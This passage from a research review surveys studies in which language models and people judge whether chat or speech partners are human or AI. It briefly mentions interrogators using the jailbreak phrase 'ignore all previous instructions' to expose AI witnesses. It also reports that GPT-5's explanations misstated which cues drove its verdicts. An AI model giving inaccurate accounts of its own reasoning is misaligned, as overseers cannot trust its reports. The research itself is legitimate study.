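| Kimi K2.6 | 55.30% | 57.45% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.53% | 55.12% |
| GPT-4 | 48.29% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.04% | 44.88% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45.60% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.86% | – |

More reasoning helped seven of the nine models tested at several reasoning settings, but never by more than five points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by nearly five points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by two. Scores also didn't always rise with each increase in reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 75.76% at a low reasoning setting, slightly less than without any reasoning.

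The choice of model matters much more than the length of reasoning. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.1 by about 18 points, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by about 8 at the high setting. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones. A judge that can't recognise the relevant differences may gain little from reasoning for longer. Alternatively, long reasoning may lead some models to abandon a correct initial judgement, but the scores don't show whether this happened to Sonnet.

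The best judges are newer than the AI witnesses, and Hager and colleagues suggest that they may have seen these witnesses' output in training. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is also newer than the witnesses but scored below 50%. To separate familiarity from skill, researchers would need AI witnesses released after the judges.

Longer conversations did not reliably make the task easier. When Hager and colleagues grouped the pairs by number of turns, accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% for Opus, from 72% to 88% for GPT-5.5 and from 79% to 100% for GPTZero, with no steady rise or fall. Much of this variation could be chance, because the groups with the longest conversations were small and the standard error for a group of 20 pairs is about 10 points. The groups may also have contained different proportions of persona-prompted witnesses, which would affect the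 scores far more than a few extra messages.

### The effect of the persona prompt

The overall scores combine two very different results. Without a persona prompt, the best language models almost always recognised the AI, but with one they did only slightly better than guessing.

| Judge | No persona (286 pairs) | d' | Persona (271 pairs) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.80% | 2.44 | 59.04% | 0.32 |
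| GPT-5.5 | 93.36% | 2.13 | 57.56% | 0.27 |
| Human interrogators | 68.53% | 0.68 | 39.85% | −0.36 |

The standard error for 271 pairs is 3.0 points at chance, so both models still did better than guessing against persona-prompted witnesses. The human interrogators did worse than guessing.

This comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because the group without a persona includes ELIZA and GPT-4o, which never had the persona prompt. Opus and GPT-5.5 both recognised ELIZA in all 61 pairs. Without those pairs, Opus's accuracy drops from 95.8% to 94.7% and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 91.6%.

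The published figures don't allow the same correction for GPT-4o, but they set a limit on how much it could matter. Even if Opus had been right in all 80 GPT-4o pairs, it would have needed to get 133 of the remaining 145 right, or 92%, to reach its total. Those 145 pairs involve GPT-4.5 and Llama without a persona, the same two models as in the persona group. The persona prompt therefore lowered Opus's accuracy against these models by at least 33 points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a drop of at least 29 points.

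People's accuracy fell by about as much. Across all of Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were right 63% of the time when GPT-4.5 and Llama had no persona and 35% of the time when they had one, a difference of 28 points. The language models acting as judges stayed above 50% because they started from a much higher accuracy.

Hager and colleagues report that GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona prompt, and the other figures support this. If we again assume that the score for ELIZA comes from GPTZero's best run, GPTZero must have been right on at least 237 of the 271 persona pairs (87%), even if it made no mistakes on the 225 pairs where the language model had no persona.

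The persona prompt affects the language models so much that their overall scores depend heavily on what share of the AI witnesses had it. If 90% of the AI witnesses had used the persona prompt and Opus had scored the same within each group, its overall score would have been about 63% instead of 78%. With 10%, it would have been 92%. The benchmark also contains only one persona, so it can't show whether a judge that recognises a laconic 19-year-old gamer would also recognise an AI posing as a talkative retired teacher.

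The judges have different weaknesses, so combining them could improve accuracy. If Opus had judged the ELIZA pairs and GPTZero had judged the rest, together they would have been right in about 94% of cases. This estimate is generous, because a real system would first have to identify the ELIZA pairs. Hager and colleagues suggest that future research test combined methods.

### Live interrogators and finished transcripts

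The human score of 54.58% comes from the original interrogators, who had to think of questions, type them and follow two conversations at once within five minutes. The models only had to read the finished transcripts, so the human score is not a fair measure of how well people would do on the benchmark's task.

The interrogators also had the advantage of being able to follow up on suspicious answers and try tricks. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or used a typical "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A model that reads the transcript benefits from such tricks only if the interrogator happened to use them.

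Comparing models with people directly would require people to judge the same 557 pairs from the transcripts, a method called a displaced Turing test. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* used this method, but with older conversations, so its results can't replace the missing human score.

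## Other experiments with AI judges

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor, Bergen and Jones, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people and language models judged the same transcripts from an online Turing test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each judged all 500 transcripts, and 109 students judged 50 each. Half of the witnesses were human, and the others were ELIZA or versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with different prompts. The judges read one transcript at a time and said whether its witness was human or AI, so they had no second witness for comparison.

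| Judge | Correct verdicts | Called real humans human | Called the best GPT-4 witness human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 64.8% | – | 50.9% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% | 58.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | – | – |

GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 witness human twice as often as it did real people. It was right on only 36% of 500 transcripts, which is too low to be plausibly explained by random guessing. It identified ELIZA, a crude chatbot, every time, but it judged more capable AI witnesses human more often than it did real people. The researchers suggest that language models imitate the human writing they learned from, and may not make the fine distinctions needed to tell their own output from it.

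GPT-4 read each transcript in isolation, while the students read 50 in a row and could get used to the witnesses. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a series of 50 transcripts with its own earlier verdicts but no feedback, its accuracy rose to 58%. The paper describes this as matching people's 58.2%, but that figure is the share of human witnesses the students recognised, and their overall accuracy was 48.6%. With only 50 transcripts, GPT-4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, so it was probably no longer doing worse than chance but may still have been guessing.

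Two statistical methods did better. One measured the probability a small language model assigned to the witness's words, and was right 62% of the time. The other, which works like DetectGPT, was right 69% of the time, although DetectGPT was right only 46% of the time on Hager and colleagues' pairs with the same scoring model. Part of the gap arises because the researchers calculated the 69% using the cut-off that worked best on these same transcripts. With equal numbers of humans and AIs, such a cut-off can't score below 50%.

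### Asking your own questions

The interrogators beat the students by 16 points, which suggests that asking the questions yourself helps. But the researchers had recruited the interrogators through social media, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) removed this problem by recruiting both groups from the same pool of students at the same time. Interrogators played 616 games, 395 of them with AI witnesses. Each AI witness was either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. Fifty other students then read transcripts of the games.

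This time the interrogators were right in 64% of games and the readers in 60%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with an advantage for interrogators of up to about eight points. Interrogators could choose their questions and see how long a witness took to reply, but they may not have made much use of either. Readers also benefit from the questions someone else asked, especially if they would have asked similar ones. The readers agreed with the interrogators' verdicts 68% of the time, compared with 55% in 2024, when the two groups came from different populations.

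GPT-4o judged the same transcripts and was right 49% of the time, significantly worse than either group of people. It recognised 92% of the human witnesses but only 25% of the AIs, because it called 81% of all witnesses human.

In *When machines judge humanness*, a 2025 preprint, seven language models acted as judges, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each asked a hidden witness up to ten questions of its own choosing. The witnesses were people or other language models, some of which had only a minimal prompt. In 238 tests, the judges identified an AI witness as AI just three times. On average, they gave human witnesses a 78% probability of being human and AI witnesses 88%.

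The judges asked most often about feelings (14% of questions), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%). These may be poor choices, because language models are trained on many descriptions of feelings and memories. Strange remarks and jailbreaks had worked best for Jones and Bergen's interrogators. The same model asked the questions and interpreted the answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two it was bad at. Researchers could find out by having human and AI judges assess each other's transcripts.

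### Six tasks in language and vision

The largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. People captioned images, named an image's main colour, listed three objects in an image, looked at images while a device tracked their eyes, responded to a word with the first word it brought to mind, and held conversations. The AI systems had to produce similar responses, including eye movements. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether responses came from a human or a machine, across 72,191 tests.

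The main finding about judges in the 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* is that even simple AI judges were better than people at telling human responses from AI ones. Most of these AI judges, though, were support vector machines, which learn from labelled examples where to draw a boundary between two groups. They had trained on many responses labelled as human or AI, while the people had seen no labelled examples. The preprint also reports how ChatGPT did without such training. The table shows the average of each judge's accuracy on human responses and its accuracy on AI responses.

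| Task | People | Trained classifier | ChatGPT without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 57% | 78% | Nearly 10 points below people |
| Word association | 53% | Well above people | Slightly above people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% | Poor, but 58% after one example |
| Main colour | 58% | Below people | Above people |
| Objects in an image | 58% | 81% | Above people |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% | Above people, by up to 8 points |

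Much of the classifiers' lead came from their training. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people feedback on a few examples and retrained the classifiers on the same number. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, and about as well on conversation. The classifiers still did better on word association, objects and eye movements. People may have done worse on eye movements because few of them have ever studied where someone else looks in a picture.

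People and classifiers also had difficulty detecting different systems. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, fooled people more than any other system. When it talked to another AI, people called it human 67% of the time, slightly more than the 64% for people talking to people. But it was the easiest conversational system for the classifier to detect. The classifier judged single sentences rather than whole conversations.

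Given one labelled example, ChatGPT performed close to chance at judging conversations in which both speakers were human or both were machines, but it did better than the trained classifier when a human talked to a machine. Human judges also recognised AI speakers more often in mixed conversations (56%) than in conversations between two AIs (43%). The contrast between a human and an AI seems to help both kinds of judge, and a benchmark that always pairs the two always provides that help.

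Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which people used a phone app to question a human and GPT-3.5 at once. The judges were right every time, even when the human witnesses pretended to be machines, much as Turing had predicted. This looks like strong evidence that judges do better when they ask their own questions, since people averaged only 57% accuracy when they judged finished conversations.

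But the two tests also differed in other ways. In the finished conversations, the topics were fixed and nobody was trying to work out whether the other party was an AI. In the live test, GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, and the length and timing of its replies may also have given it away. The researchers then repeated the test with Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards disabled. In 188 new trials, people were no longer always right, though their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. Questioning seems to help a lot against a model that reveals itself when provoked, and much less against one that doesn't, such as GPT-4o playing a casual texter.

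### Judging by ear

In principle, speech gives a judge more evidence than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight people recorded conversations with them, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long. The researchers also included conversations between people, and scripted ones in which text-to-speech programs read both sides. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human. They judged the nine systems to be human only 7% to 31% of the time.

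Then nine AI models that can process sound judged 430 of the recordings. Their average accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 72.8% for people. The table shows three of the nine.

| Judge | Human speech | Speech systems | Text-to-speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% | 62.8% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 85% | 73% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 27% | 1% | 41.2% |

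The overall scores are misleading because the set was unbalanced. It contained 142 recordings of people and 288 of machines, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, better than all nine models. SeaLLMs-Audio came second largely because it usually answered "machine", while GPT-4o Audio came near the bottom because it usually answered "human".

GPT-4o Audio recognised only one of the 144 text-to-speech recordings as artificial. Some of these used lightly edited scripts of real conversations, so the words were human and only the voices were artificial. A judge that relied only on the words would make this mistake. Li and colleagues did not test that explanation, but their other results suggest that such a judge would miss important evidence. People rated the recordings on 18 features, and the speech systems came close to humans on logical coherence and memory but fell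 well short on rhythm, stress and emotional tone. The systems also agreed and apologised too much, which a judge could detect from the text, but detecting their flat intonation would require listening to the voices.

The sound did contain enough information to identify the machines. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine judges, to predict the 18 ratings and then base its verdict on them. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 96.1%, while ordinary training on the task raised it only to 57.4%. It also correctly classified 93% of the text-to-speech recordings, a type not included in its training.

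These figures may not carry over to real phone calls, because the researchers removed cues that a listener could normally use. They evened out pauses and volume, excluded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, and left out many human conversations with interruptions.

### Guests who judge one another

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into online chat rooms, four to a room. They talked for three minutes about whatever they liked, under names such as A and B. Each participant, human or AI, then had to say which of the other three were human, without knowing how many were. People's accuracy was 72.1%, and the AI agents' was 46.9%.

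These percentages are hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say they counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. There are eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The AI agents would then have been right almost four times as often as random guessing, which doesn't fit the paper's description of them as poor judges.

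The numbers make more sense if each verdict on each guest counts separately. The paper reports that people found 65.8% of the humans (recall), and that half of the guests they named were human (precision). These figures and the 72.1% are consistent if about 28% of the guests were human. On this reading, the AI agents did slightly worse than a coin toss. People did much better at telling guests apart, since they named 66% of the humans and only about 25% of the AIs. But someone who called every guest an AI would also have scored 72%.

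The AI agents all ran on small, openly available models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, which probably made them easier to recognise and worse at judging. The sample is also too small for firm conclusions. The design is still useful because it gives people and AI systems the same conversation, the same instructions and the same chance to ask questions. With stronger models and more people, it could test whether being a good witness makes a model a good judge.

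### Why judges answer "human"

Many of these AI judges answered "human" far too often, including the interviewing models, the agents in the Turing Hotel, and GPT-4o in both text and speech. SeaLLMs-Audio, however, answered "AI" far too often. The table reports each judge's sensitivity (d') separately from its bias toward one answer (c), which is negative if the judge favours "human".

| Judge | Humans called human | AIs called human | d' | c |
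|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text (2024) | 35% | 62% | −0.70 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, text (2025) | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 |
| Student readers, text (2025) | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Student interrogators, text (2025) | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o Audio, speech | 96% | 86% | 0.72 | −1.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, speech | 58% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| People, speech | 70% | 26% | 1.17 | 0.05 |

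These figures suggest that GPT-4o separated human from AI witnesses about as well as the student readers did, although Rathi and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to the difference than people are. Its accuracy was 11 points lower because it answered "human" so often in a set where 64% of the witnesses were AIs. If it had chosen between one human and one AI each time, its d' of 0.73 would correspond to an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 69% for the readers.

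This estimate treats all the AI witnesses as one group, although they ranged from ELIZA to a version of GPT-4o prompted to write casually and misspell words. As a judge, GPT-4o called that witness human 95% of the time, more often than it called real people human, so a forced choice would not have helped in that case. The readers made the same mistake 84% of the time.

Forced choice would not have helped GPT-4 in 2024 either. It called about half of all witnesses human, so it had no bias toward either answer to correct, and its negative d' means that it called AIs human more often than it called people human. The seven interviewing models were biased toward answering "human" and also rated AIs as more human than people, since their average estimates were high for all witnesses and higher for AIs. Some of the gap between these results and Claude Opus 4.6's 78% on Hager and colleagues' benchmark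 therefore comes from the format. The rest probably reflects better judges, though the witnesses also differ.

The table also roughly shows whether skill in text carries over to speech. GPT-4o's d' was almost the same in both, but people's was clearly higher in speech, so people seem to have gained something from the voices that GPT-4o did not. The comparison is loose because the AI witnesses in speech were different systems from those in text, and people found them fairly unconvincing.

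Judges may prefer to answer "human" because they expect most participants in a chat to be human, rather than because they misunderstand the witnesses. The instructions in the text studies said only that some witnesses were human and others were AI, so a judge with that expectation would need strong evidence to answer "AI". Zhang and colleagues told human judges that exactly half of the responses came from humans, and it made no significant difference. The same experiment would be worth running on language models, whose preferences are much stronger.

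GPT-4o's preference for answering "human" matters more under Watt's criterion, which compares a machine's verdicts with people's. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 between GPT-4o and the interrogators, 0.43 between the readers and the interrogators, and 0.54 among the readers. Because GPT-4o answered "human" in 81% of games and the interrogators did so in only 51%, they could have agreed in at most 70% of games. The readers, who were not limited in this way, agreed with the interrogators in 68%, so a machine that matched human judgment as well as another human does would still give a different verdict in about one game in three.

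## Which cues judges use and whether they can report them

A judge may mistake an AI witness for a human because the AI's messages don't differ from a person's in any usable way, or because the judge missed the differences. The accuracy score is the same in both cases. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Beyond pass or fail*. They call the information a text contains about its source *encoding*, and the judge's use of that information *readout*. If encoding fails, even the best judge can only guess, but if only readout fails, another judge might succeed with the same text. They also examine *meta-readout*, the judge's ability to report what information they used.

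### Pairs of correct answers

The texts in this experiment are short answers to stories, not conversations. According to *Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (2024), the stories come from the Strange Stories test, which Happé developed in 1994. Each of the eight stories involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about what a character thinks or why they act that way. An answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points.

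Zhao and colleagues kept only answers with full marks, because otherwise a judge could have done well by assuming that wrong answers came from people. In the GPT-4 data, which Strachan and colleagues had collected, 119 of GPT-4's 120 answers were fully correct, but only 295 of the 400 human answers were. Zhao and colleagues paired each correct GPT answer with a random correct human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. The models were not told to sound human.

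The researchers recruited 3,824 people, who each judged one pair. Some had to find the human answer and others the AI answer, and all rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 judged the GPT-4 pairs in the same way, and GPT-5 judged the GPT-5 pairs. Four people and four runs of the corresponding model judged each pair in every combination of answer order and instruction.

### What the answers give away

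To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features that judges had mentioned in their explanations: length, detail, typos, redundancy, punctuation, readability, analytic tone, variety of vocabulary, conversational tone, references to emotions, references to social life, and factual errors about the story. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight *w* and adds up the weighted differences between the two answers:

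log odds that the first answer is human = b + Σ w × (feature in first answer − feature in second answer)

Here b is a constant, and the features are on a common scale. Features with positive weights are signs of a human, and those with negative weights are signs of an AI. If typos had a weight of 1.1, for example, a one-unit increase in typos would triple the odds that an answer is human, since e^1.1 is about 3.

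The regression identified the source with an accuracy of 0.983 for the GPT-4 pairs and 0.925 for the GPT-5 pairs, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were much closer to people's in length but had denser punctuation and few typos.

The regression could tell GPT-5's answers from people's using 12 features, so a judge who could not tell them apart missed a real difference. If the regression had failed, the answers might still have differed in some way that the 12 features do not capture.

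These high figures probably don't apply to Hager and colleagues' transcripts, in which a classifier based on word frequencies did no better than guessing. The language models there were instructed to pass as human, and the persona prompt ruled out much of the tidy punctuation that made GPT-5 recognizable here.

### Which features guide the verdicts

For readout, Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the judges' choices. Its weights, *r*, describe which features went with a verdict of "human", whether or not the verdict was right. Two measures compare them with the encoding weights, *e*:

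overlap = Σ |e| × |r| ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖r‖)

alignment = Σ e × r ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖r‖)

The sums run over the 12 features, and ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Overlap ignores signs, so it is close to 1 if the judge relies on the informative features, even if the judge links them to the wrong source. Alignment is close to 1 only if the judge also links each feature to the right source, and it is negative if the judge mostly links them to the wrong one.

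| Judge and task | d' | Overlap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, find GPT-4's answer | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| People, find the human answer (GPT-4 pairs) | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, find GPT-4's answer | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, find the human answer | −1.11 | 0.84 | −0.76 |
| People, find GPT-5's answer | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| People, find the human answer (GPT-5 pairs) | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
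| GPT-5, find GPT-5's answer | 2.09 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, find the human answer | 2.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The d' values are not comparable with those for Inverse Turing Bench because Zhao and colleagues did not divide by √2 and calculated d' for each pair from only eight judgements. They also applied a standard correction for perfect scores, which limits a flawless judge's d' to about 2.6. GPT-5's d' of about 2 corresponds to roughly 90% correct answers, and GPT-4's −1.11 to between 24% and 30%.

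GPT-4's tendency to pick the longer answer explains its negative score. The longer answer was usually right when GPT-4 had to find the AI and usually wrong when it had to find the human. GPT-4 may just have picked the longer answer whatever the question was, without any view about who writes at length. Zhao and colleagues instead describe a reversal, in which GPT-4 links length to AI in one task and to humans in the other. Hager and colleagues only asked their judges to find the human. Asking them to find the AI as well would show whether any of the low-scoring models had a similar tendency.

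People correctly treated length as a sign of GPT-4. They still gave it substantial weight with GPT-5, although it no longer reliably distinguished the answers, and they made little use of punctuation and typos. When they had to find the human answer, they were right only about 52% to 59% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned how older models write and had not yet adjusted to newer ones.

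Some of the evidence supports this. When looking for GPT-5's answer, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did not rely on length in this way, and they did better than people who used chatbots less. But frequent users had no such advantage when looking for the human answer. They may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to chatbots.

A randomized experiment provides better evidence that people can update their cues. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants began with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable AI writing is. Those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, while those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

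Familiarity with chatbots may help judges less when the AI is imitating a human. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often interrogators used chatbots and how well they did in live games.

GPT-5's success is harder to interpret because each model judged only its own generation's answers, so both the judge and the texts changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The newer texts were probably not easier to judge, since people did worse on them, but GPT-5 could have had an advantage in recognising its own writing.

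*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are better at detecting their own texts by having 15 models each judge texts by all 15. Four models were significantly better at detecting their own texts than texts by other models of the same generation, three were significantly worse, and eight showed no clear difference. The study did not include GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on its own texts. Self-recognition therefore probably does not explain most of GPT-5's lead.

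Judges from developers other than OpenAI also improved from one generation to the next. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy was 52% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 61% for the next generation and 94% for models from 2026.

### Whether judges can describe what they did

A judge can use a feature correctly but describe that use incorrectly. The weights in the example below are invented, and positive weights indicate a human.

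| Feature | Encoding | Judge's choices | Judge's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Punctuation | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Readability | 1 | 2 | −2 |

People's answers are slightly easier to read than the AI's, so readability has a positive encoding weight. The judge correctly tends to choose the more readable answer as the human one, but in its explanations it describes readable writing as a sign of AI.

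The alignment between encoding and choices is (9 + 6 + 2) ÷ (√19 × √17) = 0.95, so the judge reads the texts well. The alignment between choices and explanations is only (6 + 2 − 4) ÷ (√17 × √9) = 0.32. Their overlap is still 0.97, because the judge names all the right features and gets only one direction wrong.

GPT-5 misreported how it used some cues. It described greater readability, a more analytic tone and more detail as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated all three as signs of a human. The alignment between its explanations and its choices was about 0.30 in both tasks. Overlap was 0.61 when it had to find the AI and 0.64 when it had to find the human. Both measures were above chance, so GPT-5 did not simply make its explanations up.

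People described their choices better than GPT-4 did. On the GPT-4 pairs, their alignment was 0.64 when they looked for the AI and 0.62 when they looked for the human, compared with 0.10 and 0.18 for GPT-4. On the GPT-5 pairs, people's alignment was again significantly higher than the model's, but when they looked for GPT-5's answer, they were no better than chance at naming the features that predicted their choices.

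To get these figures, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o code thousands of explanations by which features they mentioned and the direction of each. Two researchers coded a tenth of the explanations by hand and agreed closely with GPT-4o, so coding errors probably don't explain much of the gap.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that each person judged only one pair, so the researchers could not check whether someone who mentioned typos had relied on them. They compared the average explanation with the average pattern of choices, and people as a group might describe their choices fairly well even if many individuals did not.

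The regression weights are also correlational. Each weight shows how a feature relates to a judge's choices when the other 11 are held constant, but a judge who calls an answer "detailed" doesn't mean detailed with all else equal. GPT-5 might call an AI answer detailed because it is long or repeats the story, whereas the regression counts length and redundancy separately. Similarly, the readability formula gives higher scores to text with short words and short sentences, but GPT-5 might call a text readable because it is well organised. Some of GPT-5's apparent misstatements could therefore come from using a word to mean something other than the measured feature.

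There is little reason to trust other models' explanations, though. Yuan and colleagues found that detectors often cite the same property for opposite verdicts. Mixtral, an older open model, mentioned coherence in 83% of its explanations when it correctly detected an AI text and in 86% when it mistook one for human writing. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from its mention of coherence about how it reached its verdict.

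Experiments on other decisions have produced mixed results. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for fictional characters, such as which flat to buy, according to randomly generated preferences. The training examples contained only the choices. They then asked GPT-4o how much weight it gave to factors such as ceiling height, and its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Training it to report such weights raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters not included in that training.

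*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the training may also have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model could later recall without observing how it decides. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) partly answers this objection with a similar experiment, in which models that reported their preferences accurately also processed the decision and the report more similarly than models that did not.

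In a third experiment, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) interfered with the internal computations of eight open models and asked the models whether anything had happened. Their answers were indistinguishable from guessing, although simple classifiers could detect the interference from the models' internal activity. Like GPT-5's judgements, this result suggests that a model can contain information that its reports don't convey. None of these experiments asked models to tell human from AI text, so it remains unknown whether judges from other companies would misreport the same features as GPT-5.

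### A moral Turing test

Researchers can test whether a cue influences verdicts by changing it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) did this with answers to moral dilemmas in *A moral Turing test*. People and two GPT-3.5-generation models had answered questions such as whether it is appropriate to push one person off a bridge to save five, and had given a reason. Another 230 people then judged whether each answer came from a human or an AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct verdict.

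Judges were right 64% of the time with text-davinci-002 and 71% of the time with its successor, text-davinci-003, so a newer model is not always harder to detect. The successor was wordier and tended to repeat the question, for example by writing that an action "is not appropriate". Judges took long answers, answers without typos and answers without "I" or "me" as signs of AI.

Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the earlier model's answers to be shorter, simpler and occasionally misspelled. After some corrections, the rewritten answers matched human ones in length and number of typos. Accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. The rewriting changed several things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, but it is stronger evidence that style affects verdicts than regression weights are.

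After rewriting removed the difference in typos between human and AI answers, judges still took a typo as a sign of a human, though less strongly than before. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this is readout without encoding. Judges no longer relied on length. They still took the first person as a sign of a human, which helped them because the rewriting had not been designed to remove the difference in first-person use.

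One cue seemed to reflect a belief about how AI systems think. In the rewritten answers, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" were more common in the AI's reasons, and judges took them as signs of AI. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people expect AI systems to weigh lives against one another. But the models' answers were no more favorable to sacrificing one person for several than people's answers were, and text-davinci-003's were less favorable when it would have to do the harm itself. So a judge could identify the source correctly by relying on a false belief about the AI's moral judgments.

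People also agreed more with answers they believed a human had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But people gave both judgements about the same answer, so some may have called an answer AI-written because they disagreed with it.

### Cues in conversation

A short answer to a set question leaves out much of what a judge can use in conversation. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finland, judges most often relied on "selfhood" to identify the witness (41% of coded sequences), followed by language (33%). None of Zhao and colleagues' 12 features directly measures whether someone describes a believable self.

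The gap between encoding and readout also appears in conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on tasks in three-person text chats, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. When asked afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI, participants did no better than chance (d' = 0.12).

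The conversations contained plenty of evidence about which participant was the AI. In groups of two people and one AI, a statistical model based on features of the messages identified the AI in 95% of groups, compared with 33% expected from guessing. It did equally well without information about response times. The AI agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and a more varied vocabulary than the people did.

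Participants misinterpreted one of the strongest cues. The AI agents scored higher than people on a measure of conversational language, but participants were less likely to call a teammate AI if that teammate's messages scored high. In their written explanations, participants mentioned fast replies and scripted-sounding messages, but the themes in these explanations were unrelated to the features that distinguished the AI agents.

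Participants in this experiment had no reason to look for an AI until the chat was over, unlike the interrogators in a Turing test. The agents also had instructions to be either supportive or contrary, which may have made their style unusually consistent and easier for the statistical model to recognise.

Comparable figures for Inverse Turing Bench are not public. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but held back the list of cues, because developers could use it to tune models to the benchmark. The transcripts are available, so other researchers could fit Zhao and colleagues' regressions to the 557 pairs and to any judge's answers. They would need separate regressions for witnesses with and without the persona prompt, because the prompt can reverse what a cue such as slang indicates.

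## Whether a high score shows theory of mind

Hager and colleagues raise a doubt about their own benchmark. If a program can pick the human without any model of minds, the inverted Turing test may not be a valid test of theory of mind. The inference they question goes like this:

1. A judge can tell human from AI conversation only if it has a model of how each kind of mind behaves.
2. A score on Inverse Turing Bench measures how well a judge tells the two apart.
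3. So a judge with a high score has a model of how each kind of mind behaves.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about measurement needs some corrections, but the premise that judges need a model of minds has much more serious problems.

### Picking the human without a model of minds

GPTZero outscored every language model on the benchmark, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on about 500 labelled pairs, matched the best of the language models. There is no reason to think either program represents what a witness wants or believes.

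*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a similar case, in which two programs play a negotiation game called Coloured Trails. One reasons explicitly about the other player's mind. The second learned statistical patterns from records of people playing, and it does about as well. Van der Meulen and colleagues compare this with opening a door for a colleague. Someone watching can't tell whether you thought about what the colleague wants or just always open doors for people.

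Claude Opus 4.6 need not work the way GPTZero does, but that doesn't show that Opus models minds. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically even if only one were intelligent. Block also argues that the processing need not resemble ours, since Martians with a very different psychology could still be intelligent. Opus might therefore model minds in its own way, or it might not model them.

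The score could still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely such a score would be with and without a model of minds:

odds after = odds before × P(score | models minds) ÷ P(score | does not)

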